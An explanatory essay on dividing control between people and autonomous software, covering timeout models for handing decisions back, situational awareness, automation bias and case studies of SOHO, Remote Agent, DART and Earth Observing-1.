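Even when people could decide in time, waiting for them may not be worthwhile. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a model for deciding whether to wait, after trying simpler rules in their own research group.

Each researcher had a software assistant that could, for example, tell colleagues whether its user would attend a meeting. At first, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. When the limit passed, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

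In the model, the value of a decision is its quality minus the cost of waiting for it. The software also estimates how likely the person is to reply by any given time. If it asks a person but takes control back at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, W(t) is the loss from waiting until then, and Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the software's decisions. The part before the plus sign covers replies that arrive before T, and the rest covers the case where no reply has come by T and the software decides.

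A hypothetical example shows how the best strategy can change. A rover stops after a fault and requests instructions from Earth. A human decision is worth 100 points, minus half a point for each minute of waiting. The answer has an 80% chance of arriving after 40 minutes and a 20% chance of missing a relay pass and arriving after 240 minutes.

| Strategy | Software's decision worth 30 | Worth 70 | Worth 90 |
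|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides at once | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Wait for Earth, however long it takes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait 60 minutes, then let the software decide | 64 | 72 | 76 |

If the software's decision is worth 90, the rover should act at once, because a slightly better decision is not worth the delay. If it is worth 30 or 70, the rover should ask Earth but not wait beyond the hour. By then, waiting for the late reply would lose another 90 points, more than the human's better judgement could gain. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that the software should eventually take back control if the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own.

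The software can also gain more time to wait for a reply. In the office, it could postpone the meeting once by a longer period, and a rover could park in a safe position. If parking loses 5 points but reduces the loss from waiting to a tenth of a point per minute, waiting for Earth is worth 87 points in the example, which is better than deciding at once if the software's decision is worth 70. In one version of the model, Scerri and colleagues found that gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person who is unlikely to reply may not use the extra time and one who replies quickly does not need it.

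The improved assistants made thousands of these choices over several months, and the developers judged the choices consistently sensible. A spacecraft team would have more trouble supplying the numbers for the calculation. People answer office messages every day, but a particular fault may happen only once, leaving little evidence of how good the software's decision would be. Some office users also wanted guarantees, so the developers let them forbid or require certain actions. A mission could likewise require approval before a rover resumes driving after certain faults, regardless of the calculation's result.

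### What a handover must convey

Scerri and colleagues point out that someone may not know they have been given control, for example because they have not read an email. A message offering control is therefore only the beginning of a handover. The party taking over needs to know:

- which functions it will control, and which stay with the other party
- when it takes control, and how to confirm that it has done so
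- the state of the equipment, including faults and recent changes
- which steps are complete, and what is still under way
- which limits apply, and why the other party made any unusual choices
- how long it has to act, and how to hand control back

When people work at different times, the reasons for decisions and any unfinished problems are easy to lose. In the proceedings edited by Ferguson and colleagues, Kirkpatrick and his co-authors recommend that planning tools let each shift record its choices and ongoing problems for the next. When a person hands work back to a machine, the machine has to detect what the person changed. Dorais and colleagues suggest a joint activity plan that both can follow, along with sensors that monitor manual work. In their example, the software monitors a crew member replacing a part in a water processor and warns them if they forget to switch the equipment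 off first.

*Telesupervised Robotic Systems and the Human Exploration of Mars* (2010) proposes robots that switch smoothly between working alone and working under a person's remote control. If a robot arm has moved since the operator last held the controls, the position of the control handle may no longer match that of the arm. The arm could jump when the operator takes over unless the system first corrects the mismatch.

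If an engineer and the software both act as though they have control, their commands can conflict. The engineer might open a valve to raise the oxygen level while the software, responding to the same reading, increases the flow from a tank. Together, these actions could add too much oxygen, even though each was reasonable alone. If neither acts, the oxygen level may drift unnoticed. This could happen if the engineer finishes a repair and assumes that automatic control has resumed, while the software is still waiting for the engineer to restore it.

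A system can prevent many of these failures by recording one controller for each function and rejecting commands from anyone else. The current controller should also keep control until the other party accepts the handover. Over a long distance, the acceptance can arrive too late. Suppose signals take 12 minutes to travel between Earth and a rover. The rover offers control at 10:00 and will withdraw the offer at 10:20 if it has received no reply. Earth receives the offer at 10:12 and accepts at once, but the acceptance reaches the rover at 10:24. By then the rover has withdrawn the offer and is still in control, while the team on Earth believes that it is in charge. If the offer had included the 10:20 deadline, the team would have known that its reply could not arrive in time.

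## How automation affects operators' situational awareness

A person who has been watching the automation instead of doing the work may take over slowly or badly, even after a clear handover message. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and usually attribute it to a loss of situational awareness. Operators of a distant spacecraft have a further difficulty, because they cannot watch the onboard software as it works. They learn what it decided only afterwards.

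### Three levels of awareness in one fault

Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the most widely used account of situational awareness, divides it into three levels. A fault on a satellite shows the difference between them. Suppose a solar panel stops turning to follow the Sun:

- **Perception:** the operator notices that the battery has fallen to 80% and that the panel is supplying less current than usual.
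- **Comprehension:** she works out that the panel has stuck, and that the low reading does not come from a faulty sensor.
- **Projection:** the battery is losing 6 points an hour and the satellite enters safe mode at 50%, so she has five hours to act.

An operator can succeed at one level of situational awareness and fail at the next. For example, if she reads the current correctly but attributes the reading to a faulty sensor, she will not realise that she has a deadline.

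Researchers can test all three levels with Endsley's method, SAGAT, in which the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the operator. The experimenter might ask how much charge remains, which part has failed and when the satellite will enter safe mode. The answers are then compared with the simulator's data.

Pausing a simulation to question operators about its current state is more objective than asking them how well they understood the situation, but it relies on memory. An operator who knows where to find the battery charge may not need to remember it. The questions can also prompt operators to watch certain readings more closely once the simulation resumes.

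### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can make operators' jobs harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, with less practice than before and less knowledge of what has been happening.

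Operators' control skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. The unpractised operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last action. People usually take over from automation after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual and their own skills may have faded.

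Operators' knowledge of how the process behaves fades in the same way. They acquire this knowledge mainly by applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. At manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over from automation immediately must make decisions with very little information.

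Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they notice problems, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

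Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if the heater for a rover's motor weakens, software that responds to temperature can run the heater for longer. The motor still reaches the right temperature each morning, and the fault becomes obvious only when the heater can no longer keep up. To detect the fault earlier, operators would need to monitor the heating time as well as the temperature.

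Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by other people's studies of industrial plants and aircraft. What it says about monitoring applies less to a rover team, whose members spend the shift building a plan rather than watching a steady display. Its point that skills fade without practice is more relevant. Perseverance's team goes back to fixed sequences in safe mode, when something may already be wrong, and people who joined after the onboard planner entered service may have had few chances to practise using them.

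*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed the argument using case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained, even though technology had become faster and more reliable since the 1980s.

### Taking over after the automation fails

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested part of this argument with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem, automated the task and then failed. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had while the system was working.

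Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively to passively processing information. If so, a better display may not be enough for an operator who only reads it. The link between awareness and decision time does not prove that one caused the other, because someone who has not made any decisions for an hour might be slow to make the next one even with a good grasp of the situation.

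A later review, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), looked for the same pattern in the combined results of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. In this research, a system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work, or if it goes beyond gathering information to making decisions and acting. Each study had to measure performance while the automation worked, as well as either performance after an unexpected failure or awareness before one.

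With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they had poorer situational awareness and performed worse after a failure. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be. If automation saves a team 10 minutes on each of 99 ordinary days but adds three hours of work on the day it fails, the team still saves 13.5 hours overall. But if the failure happens during a landing and destroys the spacecraft, the time saved does not make up for the loss.

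The main weakness of the 18 studies is that few involved real operators doing complex work. Students who have practised a computer task for an hour may lose track of it more easily than engineers lose track of equipment they have run for ten years.

### Contrary results from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effects of automation on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed test procedures for a pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situational awareness increased with the degree of automation. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

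Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) appear to have already presented the same experiment in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The rise in awareness was only just significant (p = 0.05). The crews rated their out-of-the-loop difficulty higher when the procedures were more automated, which supported the lumberjack effect.

The presentation also covered other simulator studies. In one, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it, but after examining those 17 they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and use of the automated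 procedures was optional.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the 2020 experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support kept working. It would be unsurprising if a working aid helped crews deal with a broken valve.

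They also question how the experiment measured awareness. Crews had to judge which readings were important, and they could do this from general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each test order it may have been too small to detect a difference after failure. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex work.

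Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They also object more broadly that real work is hard to place on a scale of automation. When they tried to check experts' ratings of six nuclear scenarios against technical data, such as how long the automatic devices were active, they could justify almost any rating by choosing a different formula.

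The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it matters for spacecraft because both the equipment and the automation can fail. If a rover's motor is unusually cold and the onboard planner allows more heating time, the automation is helping with an equipment problem, and the nuclear experiment is more relevant. The 18 studies are more relevant when the planner's own heating software has a fault and the team has to understand a system it normally relies on.

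In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues note that researchers had studied different forms of automation in aviation and medicine, but not extensively in space. They therefore compared forms of automation for a simulated robotic arm, both in routine conditions and when something went wrong. They examined performance and perceived workload, which don't directly measure whether operators understood what the arm was doing.

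### Automation bias and the review of AI-made plans

Automation can also mislead the person who is supposed to be checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. For example, a driver reviewing a rover route drafted by an AI model could approve a waypoint in sand because the previous 50 drafts were good.

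A better model can make the whole process less safe if the reviewer relaxes. Suppose one draft route in 50 contains a dangerous error and a careful reviewer catches 90% of those errors. One route in 500 then reaches the rover with a dangerous error. If the model improves until only one draft in 100 has such an error, but the reviewer now catches only half of them, the figure rises to one in 200.

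Recent experiments on automated advice use much simpler tasks than route planning. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes with automated cues that varied in reliability. They processed information more efficiently when the cues were valid. They were also more likely to seek help on difficult tasks, and the help influenced them more. If drivers behave the same way, they will rely most on a drafted route when the terrain is hardest to judge.

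That pattern may not hold for experienced operators. Bainbridge quotes an earlier finding that operators let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Task difficulty is different from workload, though, and a team's confidence in its own judgement probably matters too.

Mission managers could add known mistakes to some drafts to measure how well reviewers catch errors. But Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a system's failure rate makes people stop trusting it, which is a drawback of doing this in daily operations. Training exercises would avoid this problem, though people may check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise.

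Checking everything thoroughly also takes a lot of time and effort. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's answer. If drivers have to plan a complete route themselves to judge the model's draft, the draft saves them no time.

### Learning of a decision hours later

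The operators in these experiments could see what the automation was doing. A rover team, by contrast, has to combine information about three times. Suppose a rover drops a planned observation at noon, sends its data at 16:00 and will receive new commands at 09:00 the next morning. The team reads the battery charge from 16:00, tries to explain why the rover dropped the observation at noon, and plans for the charge it expects at 09:00. The onboard planner may revise the schedule again before the new commands arrive.

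*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) examined how teams could operate an autonomous spacecraft on an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where signals take about four hours each way. When a spacecraft follows a fixed sequence of commands, operators usually have one prediction to compare with the data. A spacecraft that chooses its own activities could follow thousands of courses, many of them consistent with the team's instructions, so an unexpected result might reflect a sensible decision or be the first sign of a fault.

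Limited bandwidth makes it harder for operators to find out why a spacecraft made a decision. Data about its decisions must share transmission time with science data, so the spacecraft may be unable to send every image it analysed or its full state each time it replanned. This problem is worst on the missions that most need these explanations, because long signal delays and low bandwidth are largely why spacecraft use onboard autonomy.

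If the spacecraft looks for plumes, jets of material that erupt from Triton's surface, and reports none, there may have been no plumes, or the detector may have the wrong settings. Castano and colleagues propose software that uses data from several observations to estimate how likely each explanation is.

The calculation might work as follows. Half of all passes over Triton include a plume, and a working detector finds 80% of them, so it reports nothing on 60% of passes. A misconfigured detector always reports nothing, and the team initially puts the chance of this at 5%. Neither detector gives false alarms, and the passes are independent. After *n* passes without a detection, the probability of a fault is

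0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6ⁿ)

This gives about 8% after one pass, 40% after five and 90% after ten. The fault can become apparent over a series of reports, though not from any single one.

The result depends heavily on how common plumes are. If only one pass in 20 includes a plume, a working detector reports nothing on 96% of passes, and ten passes without a detection raise the chance of a fault only from 5% to about 7%. Operators might treat the 90% figure as a fact about the detector when it mostly reflects an assumption about how common plumes are on Triton, so they would need to see that assumption next to the result.

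### A three-day test with six people

Castano and colleagues also designed displays that would let operators compare the spacecraft's data with groups of similar predicted outcomes. If the data matched a group, operators could see what had probably happened between the recorded readings. The displays would also list events that nobody had predicted and predicted events that had not occurred.

The researchers tested click-through prototypes of these tools with six people over three days. Four worked on flight projects at JPL, and two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The participants chose goals on the first day, examined detailed simulations on the second, and worked out what the spacecraft had done on the third. A facilitator operated the prototypes at their request.

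The participants planned to photograph a newly discovered plume only if the spacecraft confirmed that it still existed. The spacecraft confirmed this and photographed the plume, but the researchers had added a camera reset to the scenario, so the spacecraft captured only the lower-priority of the two older targets. The participants then had to use the data to explain this surprising choice.

Participants generally completed the tasks, and one engineer thought the groups of predictions would help when data about the onboard planner's decisions was missing. However, if two groups of predictions fit the same readings, an operator could accept the more familiar one and become confident in a mistaken explanation. The display should therefore show all the groups that fit.

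The simulations also changed how scientists negotiated. Adding the new observation cut the chance of completing one scientist's original observation from almost 100% to 70%, and the scientist felt this had compromised it. Another scientist complained that the early, simplified predictions had left out a 2% chance of completing all three observations. People could have spent a month arguing about which observation to drop before learning that they might not have to drop any.

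This trial was a useful test of the design, but it is weak evidence that the design improves awareness. It had no comparison group using ordinary tools and included no pauses to test what participants understood. Its plan, with one new plume and one camera reset, was also much simpler than a real mission.

### Rerunning Perseverance's scheduler

Perseverance's engineers can reconstruct a decision more exactly by rerunning the rover's scheduling code on Earth. According to Reich and Chien, the planner considers many versions of the schedule each time it runs, and sending a record of them all would use too much of the rover's data allowance. The rover instead sends a summary containing the schedule, the status of each activity, and the initial and final conditions.

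The diagnostic tool test_gen starts the rerun from those initial conditions and can record every step. It also reconstructs the scheduler's forecasts of energy and peak power, and shows which activities had reserved each resource. If the rover dropped a measurement, engineers can find the step where the measurement no longer fitted in the schedule and see whether energy, time or another activity kept it out.

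Running the planner's actual code is more faithful than using a simplified model of it, but Castano and colleagues note that the results are harder to interpret. An engineer has to find the reason for a decision in a long trace of calculations. The scheduler runs many times a sol, and a decision at 14:00 may depend on a delay that began at 10:00, so the engineer may have to examine several runs.

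Rerunning the rover's scheduler on the recorded readings shows how the scheduler used them, but not whether they were correct. If a temperature sensor was wrong, the rerun will reproduce the same bad decision and make it look reasonable. Engineers have to check the readings separately, for instance by comparing nearby sensors.

### Keeping people involved, and what it costs

Incremental planning keeps people active while software does the calculations. MAPGEN's operators preferred to add a few observations at a time, and Endsley and Kiris's conclusion about passive processing gives a plausible reason to expect better awareness from this. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by questioning rover planners who built similar plans in different ways. Incremental planning also takes time every planning day. An operator who adds observations in six groups and examines each result for five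 minutes spends half an hour of the shift on these checks. The method also cannot help with decisions the rover makes after the plan has left Earth.

For those decisions, the team can study predictions beforehand. The JPL trial suggests that operators find them useful, although it did not measure situational awareness. Castano and colleagues based their detailed predictions on 10,000 simulated outcomes. If each simulation took a minute, one computer would need almost a week to run them all, while 1,000 computers could finish in ten minutes. Adding computers can remove much of this delay, but people still need time to look through the results and argue about them.

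Bainbridge warns that a display that makes everything obvious may teach operators little about the system, because people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. To counter this, operators could write down what they expect the rover to do before they open the forecast. This would take a few minutes and would also reveal gaps in their understanding, but it needs testing.

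Practice at manual work has a stronger basis, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. A rover team could regularly plan a sol with fixed sequences. On Mars, this would lose some of the time and energy the onboard planner saves, so a rehearsal on Earth makes more sense, though it would take everyone involved a planning shift. The course on Perseverance's onboard planner would have taken more than 1,500 working hours in total if everyone had attended every session.

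Practice is especially important for tasks that people perform rarely and cannot pause, such as the manual docking that ended in a collision with the Mir space station in 1997. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general ways of solving problems as well as specific responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

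A staged handover gives people time to recover context before they take full control. For example, an operator might review recent events, then predict the system's next few actions, then take over one function while the automation keeps the rest. The evidence for this is indirect: plant operators found it worth arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts, and Bainbridge cites research showing that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. A half-hour overlap at each of two daily shift changes would add an hour of paid time a day for every pair of operators.

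Some faults need a response in less than half an hour. Bainbridge recommends shutting the process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, and otherwise using well-rehearsed responses to gain time. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. A parked rover can usually wait in safe mode while its team works out what happened, so the main drawback of a staged handover is lost science. A spacecraft flying past Triton cannot stop, and the chance to observe the moon may be gone by the time its team understands the fault.

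## What uncrewed missions showed about dividing control

Safe mode gives a team time to understand a fault, but the team has to use that time. On 24 June 1998, the controllers of SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, began bringing it out of safe mode about two hours after it entered, although its designers had allowed for at least 48 hours in that mode. They lost contact less than six hours after the trouble began. People made nearly all the decisions on SOHO, whereas NASA gave software far more control in the Remote Agent experiment of 1999, the DART rendezvous of 2005 and the Earth Observing-1 satellite, with very different results.

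### SOHO and the gyroscope that had stopped

The European Space Agency (ESA) owned SOHO, and a NASA contractor operated it. The spacecraft could enter safe mode by itself, but only people could bring it out of safe mode. It was about 1.5 million km from Earth, so signals took only around five seconds each way, and this delay did not contribute to what followed.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll, the rotation around the axis that pointed at the Sun:

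- **Gyro A** controlled roll in safe mode.
- **Gyro B** detected excessive roll and triggered safe mode.
- **Gyro C** controlled roll when the main attitude computer was using the thrusters.

Gyroscopes wear out, so in February 1997 the operations team changed a stored command procedure to let it stop gyro A. Any such procedure also had to turn on a software function that would restart the gyro in safe mode, but the person who made the change left that command out. According to the joint investigation board's report, NASA/ESA (1998), nobody outside the operations team learned of the change. The procedure also kept its old name, so a colleague reading the day's script would have noticed nothing new. The team first used the altered part on 24 June 1998.

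The board's timeline, in US Eastern time, shows how the mistake grew:

- **19:16:** Another scripting error had left gyro B reading 20 times the true roll rate, which triggered safe mode. Gyro A was not spinning.
- **21:25:** The team had found the error in gyro B's setting and began the recovery without checking gyro A.
- **22:34:** SOHO's thrusters started to spin the spacecraft. Gyro B detected the spin and triggered safe mode again 44 seconds later.
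- **23:53:** Gyro A showed no roll and gyro B showed a changing roll. The team decided that gyro B was faulty and switched it off.
- **00:35:** The thrusters started to spin the spacecraft again. Nearly four minutes passed before a different check, on how far SOHO pointed away from the Sun, triggered safe mode.
- **00:43:** The team lost contact. Safe mode still relied on gyro A and could not control the spin.

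The thrusters fired because the software corrected gyro A's reading for the small drift that a spinning gyroscope normally shows. Gyro A was not spinning, so it had no drift, and the correction of about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second looked like a real rotation. Over 15 minutes it added up to about 0.15 degrees. The software fired the thrusters to cancel this apparent roll, and kept firing them because gyro A could not register the real roll that resulted.

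The team had the information it needed. SOHO's computer stored the last three sets of readings from before each safe mode, and the script required operators to examine them and confirm that gyro A was spinning, but nobody did. After the first safe mode, the team also moved from a new control centre that could display those readings to an old one that could not do so conveniently. The board concluded that checking gyro A at any time during the emergency would have prevented the loss.

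The two gyroscopes disagreed, and the operators could have worked out which was wrong by comparing the readings with the thruster firings and the Sun sensor. Mission rules also required a formal review before anyone declared such an important part faulty, but nobody convened one. One of the two people who made the decision, an engineer from the spacecraft's manufacturer, was also investigating why NASA's simulator had found problems in the week's plan, which the team was already carrying out. A similar rushed recovery in March had triggered a second safe mode but done no lasting harm, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident.

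The board recommended that the agencies recheck every procedure changed since launch and formally approve changes to unusual scripts. It also asked them to decide who could depart from an agreed procedure and to have extra staff available for emergencies. Engineers meanwhile regained control of the spacecraft. NASA's *The SOHO Recovery* reports that normal operations resumed in mid-November 1998. All three gyroscopes had failed by the end of December, and by February 1999 engineers had installed software that let SOHO operate without them.

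### Remote Agent stops issuing commands

Remote Agent was the first AI planner to control a spacecraft in deep space. In the May 1999 test on Deep Space One, the ground team let it make and carry out its own plans but could take back control.

The test began at 11:00 Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Remote Agent turned the probe towards several asteroids, photographed them, started the ion engine and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. At 7:00 the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off on time. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carries a statement from JPL, reports that parts of the software were still running but the part that issued commands had stopped.

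Two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, were each waiting for the other. Programmers call this a deadlock. It can arise as follows:

1. Thread 1 checks whether an event has happened and finds that it has not.
2. Before thread 1 starts waiting, thread 2 signals that the event has happened.
3. Thread 1 misses the signal and starts waiting for it.
4. Thread 2 waits for thread 1 to respond, which it never does.

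The developers had left out a protection that would have stopped thread 2 from acting between thread 1's check and its wait. That gap is so short that ground tests had never produced the deadlock. If the chance of hitting it were 1 in 10,000 per run, a team could run the software 1,000 times and still have a 90% chance of missing the fault.

A different method can find such faults without relying on luck. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how researchers used SPIN, a program that examines the possible orders of events in a model of the software. Early in development, SPIN found five timing errors that the developers acknowledged testing would have missed. However, the researchers had to write much of the model by hand, and they had not applied SPIN to the part of the software that failed in flight.

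The ground team did not restart the software immediately. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* explains that the probe was safe and healthy, so the team could first send commands that revealed more about the software's state without changing it. The team then stopped the experiment and found the cause. The developers wrote a fix, but managers decided there was too little time to test it. They judged that the fault was unlikely to recur and ran a shorter test with the original software. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the experiment met all its objectives.

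### DART and the satellite it could not avoid

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, launched on 15 April 2005 for a 24-hour mission to approach MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it. (NASA later reused the name for a probe that deliberately hit an asteroid.) People made all their decisions before launch. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers gave DART no means of receiving commands, which they considered consistent with demonstrating autonomy.

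DART's software continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and restarted from the GPS receiver's readings. But the receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so each restart reintroduced the error, and the estimates drifted until they triggered another restart about three minutes later.

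A setting called the gain should have limited this drift. In a simplified form, the software calculates

new estimate = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

where K is the gain. Suppose the software makes this calculation once a second, the position measurements are accurate, and the speed error adds 0.6 metres each time. If K is 0.1, the position error settles at about 5 metres. If K is 0.005, it heads towards 119 metres. If the software restarts at 50 metres, the higher gain prevents another restart and the lower gain causes an endless series of them.

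DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, had not tested the change properly. The investigators found that the original gain would have ended the cycle. Earlier simulations had missed the problem because they modelled the GPS receiver's speed measurements as perfect. Most of the team did not realise that the software used those measurements.

The faulty estimates made DART fire its thrusters far too often. Ground staff noticed odd navigation data during the rendezvous and then saw that DART was using too much propellant, but they could not intervene.

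The same error led to the collision. DART was supposed to switch on its sensor's distance measurements after passing through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so it could steer towards the satellite but could not measure the distance to it. Its collision avoidance system relied on the same faulty estimates. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

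Almost four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because its software calculated that the propellant had run out. About 30% remained, though this would not have been enough to complete the mission. DART met none of its 14 objectives for close operations. MUBLCOM suffered no apparent serious damage and returned to service.

The investigators recommended that future rendezvous spacecraft have a collision sensor independent of their main navigation sensors. They also wanted engineers to check simulations as rigorously as flight software, and to consider what happens when a part gives poor readings instead of failing completely.

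### Earth Observing-1 hands over in stages

NASA gave software control of Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) more gradually. The satellite had been photographing Earth since 2000 and had already met its original goals. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) says this let the team accept more risk than it could have on a new mission.

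Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, list who did each job before and after the change. The main differences were as follows:

| Decision | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the targets | People | People |
| Choosing targets and scheduling transmissions | People | Software on the ground |
| Turning the plan into detailed commands | People on the ground | Software on the satellite |
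| Replacing a target after a new discovery | People, over days or weeks | Software on the satellite, within hours |
| Changing the satellite's orbit | People | People |

The new software ran on the data recorder's processor, separate from the main computer. One program made the plan, another checked each command before sending it, and the satellite's original software still had its own protections.

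The team introduced the software in stages:

- **From 2003:** Engineers tested parts of the system in orbit before combining them.
- **January 2004:** The software planned and took pictures and sent them to Earth. After each test, engineers restored the original software.
- **March to May 2004:** The software began choosing new targets and deciding which pictures to keep. When it judged whether a picture was too cloudy, it issued a dummy command instead of deleting the picture, so people could check its judgement.
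- **November 2004:** The software became the satellite's main planning system.

On 7 May 2004, the software detected increased heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. It dropped a planned picture of another volcano, Stromboli, and photographed Erebus again six and a half hours after the first picture. Chien and colleagues estimate that getting the second picture would previously have taken 12 to 26 days. The software could swap the targets because scientists had already ranked them.

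JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* states that annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 financial years, and attributes about half of the saving to the new software. The claimed hundredfold increase in science is per megabyte sent to Earth. In JPL's figures, the software reduced 97,350 megabytes of pictures to 837 megabytes of useful results. That is valuable when transmission time is scarce, but scientists did not get a hundred times as many observations.

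By July 2005, the team had recorded about 25 anomalies, four of which had led to lost pictures. The most common cause was an incorrect model of the satellite. For example, the instruments received commands several seconds late, which mattered for a picture that took eight seconds. The ground tests had not revealed this because they used simulated instruments. Engineers corrected the delay by having the software send the commands earlier.

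Operators could also disrupt the schedule by sending commands from the ground. The planner detected the effect as an unexplained change in the satellite's condition and might rearrange much of the schedule in response. Operators therefore needed a way to tell the planner what they had done, or to stop it from reacting.

The software remained in use until 2017. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports more than 67,000 pictures and about 3 million commands. This is strong evidence that software can run a satellite's routine work for years, but weaker evidence that it can handle work such as orbit changes, which people continued to do.

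### Poor management or a poor division of control?

SOHO's investigators blamed overwork, unclear leadership and unapproved changes. In *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006), Scott Croomes, who led the DART investigation, says the failure had no single cause. His board listed inexperience, schedule pressure and poor software development among the root causes, but not the missing command link. On this reading, the division of control mattered little, and a competent team could have made either mission work.

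That is probably true of the original mistakes. If SOHO's procedure had contained the missing command, or if DART's engineers had tested the lower gain, the missions might have gone well under the same division of control. But people make mistakes on every mission, and the division of control affects how much damage those mistakes do. One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the mistake the same and change only who could act on it.

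If SOHO's command system had required a second engineer's approval to switch off gyro B, the spacecraft would have kept a protection that had caught the spin in 44 seconds. This might not have saved the spacecraft, because safe mode still depended on gyro A, but it would have given the team more time to find the real fault. Software that kept the spacecraft in safe mode until gyro A was spinning would have been better still. SOHO therefore counts against treating people as a safe fallback when they are rushed and can switch off protections, but people also rescued the spacecraft, so the case does not support removing people from control.

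If the ground team could have sent DART a single command to back away, the spacecraft might not have hit another satellite, though its navigation would still have been faulty and the mission would still have failed. Staff saw signs of trouble well before the collision, so they might have sent the command in time if they had been in contact with DART. The command would have been much less useful after the collision avoidance system activated, 83 seconds before impact. By the timing test for ground control, people would probably have been too slow at that point, and an independent collision sensor would have offered better protection.

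Like DART's, Remote Agent's software contained a fault that testing had missed. Its team could investigate and intervene, and the experiment recovered within days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DART, because a probe approaching a satellite is in much more danger than one thrusting gently through empty space.

Extensive testing may have contributed to EO-1's success alongside staged delegation, but it could not catch every fault. The team had only two months and enough computer time for about 2,400 runs. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 38 settings it wanted to vary would have required about 275 billion. Some faults therefore reached orbit, where the separate protections and gradual handover helped limit their effects. Mistakes also mattered less because EO-1 could usually photograph a place again.

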